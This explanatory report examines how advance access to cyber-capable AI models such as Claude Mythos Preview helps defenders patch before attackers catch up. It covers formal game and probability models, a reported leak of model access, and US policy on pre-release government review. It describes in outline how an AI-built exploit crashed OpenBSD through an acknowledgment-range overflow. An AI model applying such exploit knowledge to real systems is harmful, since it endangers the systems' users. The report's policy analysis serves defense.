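# Using advance warning of AI model releases to prepare cyber and biosecurity defenses

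## What lead time is and who could use it

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a program that gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could start repairs before similar models spread.

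How much defenders can get done depends on their lead time, which is the time between their first warning of, or access to, a more capable model and the moment attackers can use the same capability. The idea is older than Mythos Preview. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal from a US policy group called the Federation of American Scientists, argued that defenders need lead time to coordinate and develop countermeasures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a slightly narrower term, "preparation time", in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It means the period in which defenders who already have the best models can act before the same capability may become available without the same safeguards. Lead time also covers organizations that never get the model but hear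 that it is coming.

Lead time is $L = t_a - t_d$, where $t_d$ is the date a defender first has warning or access and $t_a$ is the date an attacker can first use the capability. The first date varies between defenders and the second between attackers. A criminal group may have to wait until someone publishes a capable model, while a government may build its own in secret. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cites assessments that China either already had capabilities like those of Mythos Preview or would have them in slightly less than a year. A water company could therefore have months of lead time against a criminal gang but none against a foreign intelligence service.

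The end of lead time also does not mean that a disaster has begun. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that little had visibly changed more than a month after a comparable model became free to download. By 30 October, after a series of serious disclosures and reported hacks, he largely stood by the claim but was nervous.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

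A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers on the internet number the data they send one another, and the receiver acknowledges the ranges that have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This does no harm in ordinary traffic. The exploit is a message that acknowledges a range starting about two billion away from the real number. The subtraction OpenBSD uses to compare numbers then overflows, so the system treats the start number as both below one limit and above another, and the machine crashes.

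Many vulnerabilities never become working exploits. Anthropic's researchers also used Mythos Preview to find a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, and judged that it would be hard to turn into one.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw the software's developers did not know about, so the "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in its April announcement were discoveries, not attacks.

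The fix is a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. It protects a system only once someone installs it, and until then the published change can show attackers where to look. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap.

Someone who finds a software flaw normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the software's maker and publishing it only after an agreed time, often 90 days. Anthropic allows itself up to 90 days plus another 45. To show that it held findings it could not yet describe, it published cryptographic hashes of some of them. These are short codes that reveal nothing about a document but let anyone check later that it matches. Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities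 and Exposures) number, so that a software maker, a security firm and a hospital's IT department know they mean the same flaw.

### Why one model serves both sides

Attackers and defenders do mostly the same work. Carlini and colleagues describe putting a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asking Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and produced either nothing or a bug report with a proof-of-concept exploit. A maintainer can use that exploit to confirm that the flaw is real, and an attacker can use it to attack the program.

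Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this skill, which came with general gains in writing code, reasoning and working alone. The same gains made the model better at patching, but the abilities to patch and to attack can improve at different rates. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so defenders could take comfort in that imbalance for only about one model generation.

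When a model could help attackers, developers add safeguards such as classifiers that detect and stop dangerous requests, but a request to find a security flaw can look the same whether an attacker or a defender types it. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general release of such a model. Defender-first access avoids this problem by limiting the model to people who protect systems until its public release.

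### Warning, access and findings

People often use "early access" for any of three things a defender may receive: a warning that a model is coming, access to the model, or specific findings that someone else made with it. An example from the Federation of American Scientists includes all three. A developer discovers that its new model can find and exploit flaws in simulated systems, and it reports this to a government coordinator, who passes the warning to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA checks the claim, then arranges access with the developer and infrastructure companies so that the model can be run on their systems. The findings are a list of flaws that need patching.

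A warning consists of a rough date and a description of what the model can do. A hospital that gets one can make an inventory of its machines, take those it doesn't need off the internet, replace software that no longer receives patches, arrange times for emergency maintenance and ask for money. None of this requires knowledge of a particular flaw, and the hospital can't learn from the warning which of its systems have one. Warnings are easy to pass on and can reach every organization in a country, though a public one reaches attackers too.

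A defender with access to the model can use it to search for flaws in its own systems. A software maker can run the model on private code that no outside researcher has seen, and a bank can have it try to break into the bank's own network. This takes money and skilled people. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, which produced the crash described above and several dozen other findings. Somebody then has to check the output. Anthropic hired professional contractors to validate reports by hand before sending them to maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of a sample of 198 reports, but an organization with no security staff has no way of identifying the ratings an expert would dispute.

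Findings are the most specific help and require the least from the recipient. A volunteer who maintains a small library can fix a reported flaw without using the model that found it. Findings have to be acted on quickly, because any attacker who learns of one before the patch is in place can use it. Findings alone also don't protect systems. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the company had found. Organizations that can't change the software they run, including most hospitals and utilities, have to wait for the patch or find a way to shield their systems until it comes.

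### The people and organizations involved

The Federation of American Scientists sorts the participants into finders, coordinators and defenders. Several have more than one role.

- AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and China's Z.ai, usually learn first what a model can do, and they decide who gets it and when.
- Software makers, such as Microsoft and Apple, control their own code and are normally the only ones who can patch it.
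- Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after freely available code that a great deal of commercial software contains.
- Infrastructure operators run hospitals, banks, power grids and water systems, often with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.
- CISA directs the cyber defense of civilian federal agencies and advises infrastructure operators.
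- The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks, designates "covered frontier models", those with advanced cyber capabilities.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, tests what new models can do.
- DNA-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and many of them do synthesis screening: they check orders against sequences of concern and check who is ordering.
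- Health agencies watch for outbreaks, advise doctors and hospitals, and help arrange medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against a biological threat.

Test results can warn defenders before a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date. It reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network in one of ten attempts.

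### A timeline from first access to open weights

A more capable model passes through up to four points on its way to attackers.

1. Government access. Officials can test the model and brief others before outside organizations use it. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary period of up to 30 days. That order came in June; in April Anthropic mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with US officials.
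2. Trusted-partner access. A trusted partner is an organization chosen to receive the model before general release. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, and on 2 June the company announced about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and health care.
3. Public release. Anyone can use the model, normally behind the developer's safeguards. Anthropic planned no such release for Mythos Preview. By August, however, UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed the same simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.
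4. Equal capability elsewhere. Another developer catches up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview: Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, followed in August.

Lead time can end at the third point or the fourth, depending on who controls the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, permanently loses those options on release. An open-weight developer can still give defenders some head start. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article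 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

If the lead time ended when GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August, a partner that began using Mythos Preview in March had about five months. Organizations that joined in June had less than three, and everyone outside the program had only the public warning of 7 April. Under Anthropic's disclosure limit, a flaw that the company reported on 7 April could stay confidential for 135 days, until 20 August, which is nearly all the time between the public warning and the release of the weights.

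Whether GLM-5.3 ended the lead time that began with Mythos Preview depends on the measure. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), treats it as one of the "similarly capable models" that Project Glasswing was meant to get ahead of. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, combined scores from many tests and placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Mythos Preview, so by that measure defenders had slightly longer. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose parameters were released in November and which matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Defenders' lead time against attackers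 who rely on open-weight models therefore ended sometime between late August and November.

### Software updates and slower defenses

The same four points apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but defenders can do different things between them. Defenders can change many cyber defenses with a software update. Firefox and Google Chrome both ship updates every week, as Ament and colleagues note, so a browser maker that learns of a flaw on Monday may have protected many of its users by the end of the following week. Many biological defenses need laboratories, factories and people. For example, scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, a plant has to produce it in quantity, and nurses have to give it to patients one at a time. Early access to a model might speed up development and testing, but it does little to speed up production or vaccination.

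A few weeks are usually enough to find and close particular holes in software, while in biology they are usually enough to brief people, check stockpiles and order supplies that will arrive much later. There are exceptions in both fields. A DNA-synthesis company can update its screening software and databases much as a browser maker updates a browser, and a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can safely patch the computer that controls a turbine.

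## Why a head start could help: two formal models

Giving defenders a model early could help because attackers may gain more than defenders if both get it on the same day. An attacker has to find a flaw and make an exploit work, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, publish it and wait for people to install it. A better model speeds up only some of the defender's steps.

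A model can hurt defenders even when it gives both sides the same speedup in finding flaws and writing code. As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs 80 days to find a flaw and build an exploit. The software's maker needs 40 days to find the flaw and write a patch, and its customers take another 60 days to install it. Attackers can use the flaw from day 80 to day 100. If both sides then get a model that doubles the speed of everything except installation, the exploit is ready on day 40 and the last customer installs the patch on day 80. The exposed period grows from 20 days to 40. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) expresses this period as $\max(0,\ \text{repair time} - \text{exploit time})$.

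*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to expect attackers to benefit first. An attacker loses little when an attack fails and can try again, but a faulty patch can break the system it was meant to protect, so people have to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to assure the quality of AI tools, and attackers don't need one. Guo and colleagues thought defenders could eventually gain the advantage, and recommended early access as one way to help them do so. They were writing in April 2025, when AI did little patching in practice, and their points about testing and installing patches have held up better than their doubts about AI's ability to write them.

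*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers, from contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems at the same time. The contests had no maintenance windows and no customers who put off updates. If the result holds more widely, attackers' advantage in practice comes mostly from delays in installing patches that have already been written.

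### The developer as first mover

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the argument as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer moves first and chooses $W$, the number of rounds for which the defender has the new model and the attacker does not. $W = 0$ is an ordinary public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

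The defender and attacker then compete over the same one to three flaws for up to 48 rounds, each representing a week. Each player can try one step on one flaw per week. The defender must detect a flaw, then create, test and ship a patch. The attacker must detect a flaw and create an exploit, which it can then use every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also skip detection and work backwards from the patch.

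Shipping always succeeds. The preparatory steps succeed with a probability $\kappa$ that depends on the step and on the player's model, and a failure costs a week. The defender has the new model's probabilities, $\kappa^{\text{new}}$, from the start, unless there is an embargo. The attacker's probabilities depend on the window:

$$\kappa_{\text{attacker}}(t) = \begin{cases} \kappa^{\text{previous}} & \text{if } t < W \\ \kappa^{\text{new}} & \text{if } t \geq W \end{cases}$$

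A week of attacks on a flaw does damage $d(1-c)$, where $d$ is the damage when nobody has the patch and $c$ is the share of systems that have installed it. The paper takes an average repair time of about 63 days from an industry report, so $c$ rises in a straight line from zero to 100% over the nine weeks after the patch ships, regardless of which AI model anyone has. An attacker whose exploit is ready the day the patch ships can therefore still do as much damage as five weeks of attacks on completely unpatched systems would.

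To solve the game, the authors start from the last week and work backwards. At each point they calculate the best the defender can do against an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible:

$$V(\theta) = \max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} M(\theta)\, y$$

Here $\theta$ records how far each player has got with each flaw, and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the defender and attacker choose their actions. Each entry in the table $M$ adds this week's result to the expected value of the weeks that remain. The authors solve this once for every possible window, and the developer picks the one with the highest payoff:

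$$U(W) = u_{\text{defender}}(W) - c_{\text{delay}} \times W$$

The defender's welfare, $u_{\text{defender}}$, is the negative of the sum of the damage suffered and a small penalty for each action. The developer in this game cares about the defender's welfare and about its own losses from holding the model back.

### Where the numbers came from

Nobody has measured how often a model completes one of these steps in a week of real work, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the rates while playing five security experts, including a malware reverse engineer and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert received benchmark results and developers' documentation and estimated the weekly success rates of five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The procedure comes from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) and imitates a Delphi study, in which experts see an anonymous summary of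 one another's estimates and then revise their own.

For Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimates were 31% for detecting a flaw, 26% for creating an exploit, 31% for creating a patch and 37% for testing one. For Opus 4.6, they were 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. A step with success rate $\kappa$ takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with one week for shipping, gives these average times:

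| Models in use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

By the paper's own rates, the attacker finishes first with equal models only from about Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, although the paper treats this as always true. With GPT-4o, the patch ships first despite the extra steps, because the panel judged GPT-4o especially bad at writing exploits. The attacker's lead in this game thus depends partly on GPT-5.1's estimate that exploit-writing has improved faster than patching. The jump in working Firefox exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is consistent with that estimate but does not prove it.

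### What the game recommends

When the attacker and defender both upgraded from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6, attack frequency fell to 0.26. The paper concludes that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and that improving both sides' models does little for defenders.

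They then solved the game for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws. The developer's best window was 24 weeks, or about five and a half months. That is slightly longer than the roughly five months the earliest Glasswing partners had before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

To test how much the answer depended on the panel, the authors drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four steps from one model to the next, and solved the game again, with a single flaw, for each set. Some period of defender-first access was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step. The share was lowest for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and highest for the step to Mythos Preview, where the median window was 12 weeks.

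The draws vary only the success rates, so the 80–95% figure is not the probability that early access works. Everything else stays fixed, including the cost of delay. The authors set that cost at 0.05 per week, which makes a week's delay equivalent, for the developer, to one-twentieth of the damage from a week of attacks on one wholly unpatched flaw. No public data support this figure, which the authors chose from the range where a limited window came out best in a test case. The 24-week window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, so if the delay cost were three times as high (0.15 per week, or 3.6 over 24 weeks), the developer would do better to release immediately than to wait that long. A shorter window could still be better than immediate release. For the step to Mythos Preview, some pre-release remained optimal at every delay cost the authors tried.

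The 80–95% range of success rates is probably too narrow as well, because GPT-5.1 played every expert behind it. Lorenz and Fritz found that after discussion, different "experts" played by one model disagreed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the same expert played by different models disagreed by 4.4. They advise against using the final spread within a panel as a measure of uncertainty. Their panels predicted benchmark scores well, with the two frontier models' predictions correlating with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But a weekly success rate against real software, unlike a benchmark score, cannot be checked.

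### Whether protection arrives in time

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get an equivalent model until the window closes. A real attacker might steal one, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival's. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model around that possibility. It has three times in it:

- $T_P$ is how long the chosen defenders take to turn access into working protection.
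- $T_S$ is how long a sophisticated attacker takes to get an adequate substitute for the model.
- $\tau$ is the length of the private window before public release.

The head start does its job only if

$$T_P < \min(T_S, \tau)$$

A defender who has the model but hasn't finished deploying a fix when the attacker catches up has gained nothing by this test. To turn the condition into a probability, Commey assumes that $T_P$ and $T_S$ are independent and follow exponential distributions with rates $\mu$ and $\lambda_S$. The average deployment time is then $1/\mu$ and the attacker's average acquisition time is $1/\lambda_S$. For each moment in the window, multiply the chance density that the defender finishes just then, $\mu e^{-\mu t}$, by the chance that the attacker still has no substitute, $e^{-\lambda_S t}$. Adding these up from the start of the window to its end gives

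$$P(\text{success}) = \int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t} e^{-\lambda_S t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

If attackers need an average of 180 days to get a substitute and defenders need an average of 60 to deploy protection, the fraction in front is 0.75. A 30-day window multiplies that by about 0.49, giving a 36% chance of success, while a 90-day window gives a 65% chance. These inputs are illustrative and weren't measured in any real program. The table shows how the results change with different inputs.

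| Average deployment time | Average time for attackers to catch up | 30-day window | 90-day window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 180 days | 36% | 65% | 75% |
| 20 days | 180 days | 73% | 89% | 90% |
| 60 days | 90 days | 34% | 55% | 60% |

Cutting the average deployment time from 60 days to 20 raises the chance of success in a 30-day window from 36% to 73%. Tripling the window while keeping the 60-day average would help less. The attackers' speed makes little difference over 30 days, because most failures are deployments that aren't finished when the window closes. In a bleaker example from Commey, deployment takes two years on average and attackers catch up in three months on average. Defenders then succeed about 11% of the time with a year-long window, and a longer window adds almost nothing.

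The exponential assumption overstates how much short windows help. It implies that an unfinished deployment is as likely to finish the next day on day 2 as on day 50, so 39% of deployments that take 60 days on average are finished within 30. Real repairs have stages that nobody can skip. If every deployment took exactly 60 days, a 30-day window would never succeed and a 90-day window would succeed 72% of the time. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025), a study of how long libraries in the Java repository Maven took to resolve vulnerabilities, rejected the exponential distribution for its data. The formula helps show which input matters, but planners who have a real schedule should use that instead.

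### Whom a restriction delays

Defenders outside the program also have to wait for a substitute. Commey calls their average rate of acquiring one $\lambda_D$ and asks who spends more time with the capability while a developer keeps its model under control. For a group that acquires substitutes at rate $\lambda$, the expected time with access is

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{r(\lambda + r)}$$

where $r$ is a discount rate that makes distant years count for less. This increases with $\lambda$, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$. This is the "access inversion" result.

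In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take about 1.43, with a discount rate of 35% a year. If the developer released the model immediately, both groups would have it for 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, attackers have access for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90. Restriction therefore reduces access more for the defenders it is meant to protect (by 0.95 years) than for attackers (by 0.77). A well-funded criminal group can plausibly find a way around an access list sooner than a county hospital can. But these rates are also illustrative, and if defenders found a substitute faster than attackers, restriction would reduce attackers' access more.

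Access inversion doesn't show that developers should release everything, because attackers with few resources may have no substitute for a restricted model. Restriction can then keep nearly the whole capability from them, and developers can't recall weights after publishing them. Commey compared four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate release of open weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the defender-first window was best in 31% and immediate release with safeguards in 44%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the ranges Commey chose. But a pre-release is best much less often here than in the game, partly because attackers have another way to get the capability and the comparison includes the benefits of wider access.

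### What the models leave out

Both formal models assume that the AI model doesn't leak beyond the chosen defenders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. A leak to an attacker would end the head start, so leaving out leaks makes early access look better than it is.

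The size of the effect depends on the number of recipients. If 200 organizations, about as many as Glasswing had after June, each had a 2% chance per year of letting the model reach an attacker, there would be a leak every three months on average. Adding this risk to the attackers' other routes lowers the 65% in the example above to about 48%. The 2% is a guess, but each organization added to protect more systems also slightly raises the risk of a leak.

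**Patches that don't work.** In the game, a tested patch always closes the flaw, and in Commey's model, a finished deployment always protects. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of an AI security competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, examined patches that had passed every automatic check. Human reviewers found that 38% of the patches from one baseline agent and 46% of those from another were still wrong. Newer agents make such mistakes too. In *PatchBench* (2026), an extra check on how the patched program behaved lowered agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points on average. The coding agent Codex wrote 18 patches that failed only this check, and all 18 left the vulnerability in place. Assuming that every patch works also makes a head start look too good. If one patch in ten didn't work, the 65% would become 58%. A published patch that only partly fixes a flaw may even leave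 defenders worse off, since it shows attackers where to look.

A related problem is that a defender may fix different flaws from the ones an attacker finds. In the game, the players race over the same few vulnerabilities. But Guo and colleagues hypothesize that two searches with the same model may turn up different flaws, because the model's output is partly random. The more this happens, the less protection a given number of patches provides.

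**Uneven rollout.** If defenders still average 60 days overall, but half average 20 days and the other half 100, then 73% of the fast half and 24% of the slow half succeed in a 30-day window. That is 48% overall, compared with 36% for a uniform group. The simple model was therefore too pessimistic if harm depends on how many systems remain exposed, but far too optimistic if an attacker needs only one way in. Among ten organizations that each average 60 days, the chance that all ten finish within 90 days is about 8%, even if no attacker catches up early. The game's assumption that every system has the patch after nine weeks is also generous. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of how Linux fixes reach Android, found that at least 44% of the cases measured were still unpatched after 90 days.

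**Limited capacity for repairs.** The game allows at most three flaws, while Mythos Preview found thousands. Going from one flaw to two doubled the developer's best window from 12 weeks to 24. Faghani models an organization's repairs as a queue, which stays stable only while usable findings arrive more slowly than staff can fix them. Beyond that point the backlog grows and the sorting gets worse, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that when either discovery or patching is the bottleneck, speeding up the other may achieve little. Limited capacity makes success within any fixed window less likely, but it can also strengthen the case for a longer window, as the second flaw did in the game.

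**Defenders who are not chosen.** Landolt and colleagues assume a single defender who always gets the AI model and whose patches eventually reach everyone, which overstates what a program with few partners can do. Commey notes that his own formal model has the opposite error. It leaves out anyone outside the program who finds a substitute before public release, so it undervalues the window when many do. Outsiders can also benefit without any AI model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing's effects, found that outside researchers shifted their attention to the code of firms without access, though firms in excluded countries fell behind.

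Most organizations would receive the benefit as an ordinary software update, and many are slow to install those. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

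## How long the head start lasts

The 30-day and 90-day windows in the examples above match periods the US government considered in the spring of 2026. A draft executive order would have let officials access a new model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other organizations. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to a summary by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days.

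Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR doesn't explain that number, but a finished model earns little while officials test it, and a rival may release first. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, also said the industry generally feared that a voluntary review would later become mandatory.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, in consultation with other agencies. The benchmark must include a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

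The agencies must also work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and choose trusted partners jointly with the government. The section does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The government's access can last up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with what the White House text calls "other trusted partners". Public release comes after this partner stage, although news reports often describe the government's access as 30 days before public release. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 March, partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April, officials have 60 days before public release and partners have 30. The order sets no length for the partner stage, which could last months or a single day. The government's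 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give officials three days and still comply with the order.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered frontier model under the order's text. Health agencies therefore can't count on this process for advance warning of such a model.

### The unpublished framework

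On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but didn't publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts of a meeting with AI companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what counts as either. During the government's review, the model would be in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did.

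The framework excludes open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that the vetting would focus on the top products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This leaves a large gap, because a developer in China can publish the weights of a comparable model partway through a timetable that the government has agreed with Anthropic.

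According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including adding their developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access to the models without a license. A listing might keep an American bank from using a Chinese model, but it wouldn't take the weights away from a criminal who had already downloaded them.

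At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This makes sense for testing, because a model's abilities and safeguards can change late in development, but it leaves less time to prepare defenses. If a company hands over its model a week before public release, the government's review and the partners' head start both have to fit into that week.

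Even the companies involved have only a partial record of the rules. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the White House had shown them the final text but hadn't let them scan or photograph it. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to assuming that developers would know when they were making one.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organizations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers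 at a disadvantage and left Congress without information it needed to write legislation.

The administration had defended the secrecy on 3 August, before either of these criticisms. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified. A Semafor column offered a more forgiving explanation, that there wasn't yet much to hide.

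The case for secrecy is stronger for the benchmark's tasks than for the rules for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing the tasks might help developers train models to the test and show attackers what the NSA worries about. Publishing the partner rules carries much less risk, and it would let a power company arrange contracts, staff and secure computers before a model arrived. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommended public criteria for partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who meets it, and proposed independent assessors from federally funded research centers. It acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time, which would presumably come out of the same 30 days.

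The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Public test results may not supply the missing information. In June, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. CAISI and UK AISI nevertheless published results for Kimi K3 in July, so if the report is right, the instruction had exceptions or didn't last.

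### The intervals in 2026

Only a few releases have public dates for both ends of the interval, and most of those came before the framework was complete.

| Model | First date for defenders | Public access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April: announcement, with partners already using Mythos Preview | 9 June: Fable 5 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: limited preview | 9 July | 13 days |
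| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August: public warning | From 3 September, in stages | 27 days to first release |
| Anthropic's delayed model | 30 November: announcement of the delay | Mid-January 2027 at the earliest | About 6 weeks |

The 63 days in the first row are counted from the public announcement, but partners joined at different times, so some had longer head starts and others had shorter ones. A partner that began using Mythos Preview in March had ten to fourteen weeks before Fable 5 arrived, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic announced on 2 June had about a week, if their access began that day.

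Anthropic derived Fable 5, the public model, from a stronger one, Mythos 5, and added safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. Only organizations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The partners' advantage therefore shrank on 9 June to whatever the safeguards could keep from the public.

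*Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. That stage lasted 13 days, one day less than some in the industry had wanted for the government's review alone. A browser maker could ship one or two weekly updates in that time. In the illustrative calculation, where deployment takes 60 days on average and attackers take 180 days to catch up, a 13-day window gives a success rate of about 19%, and the exponential assumption makes even that figure too high.

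OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra differently, warning the public well before anyone outside the company could use the model. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

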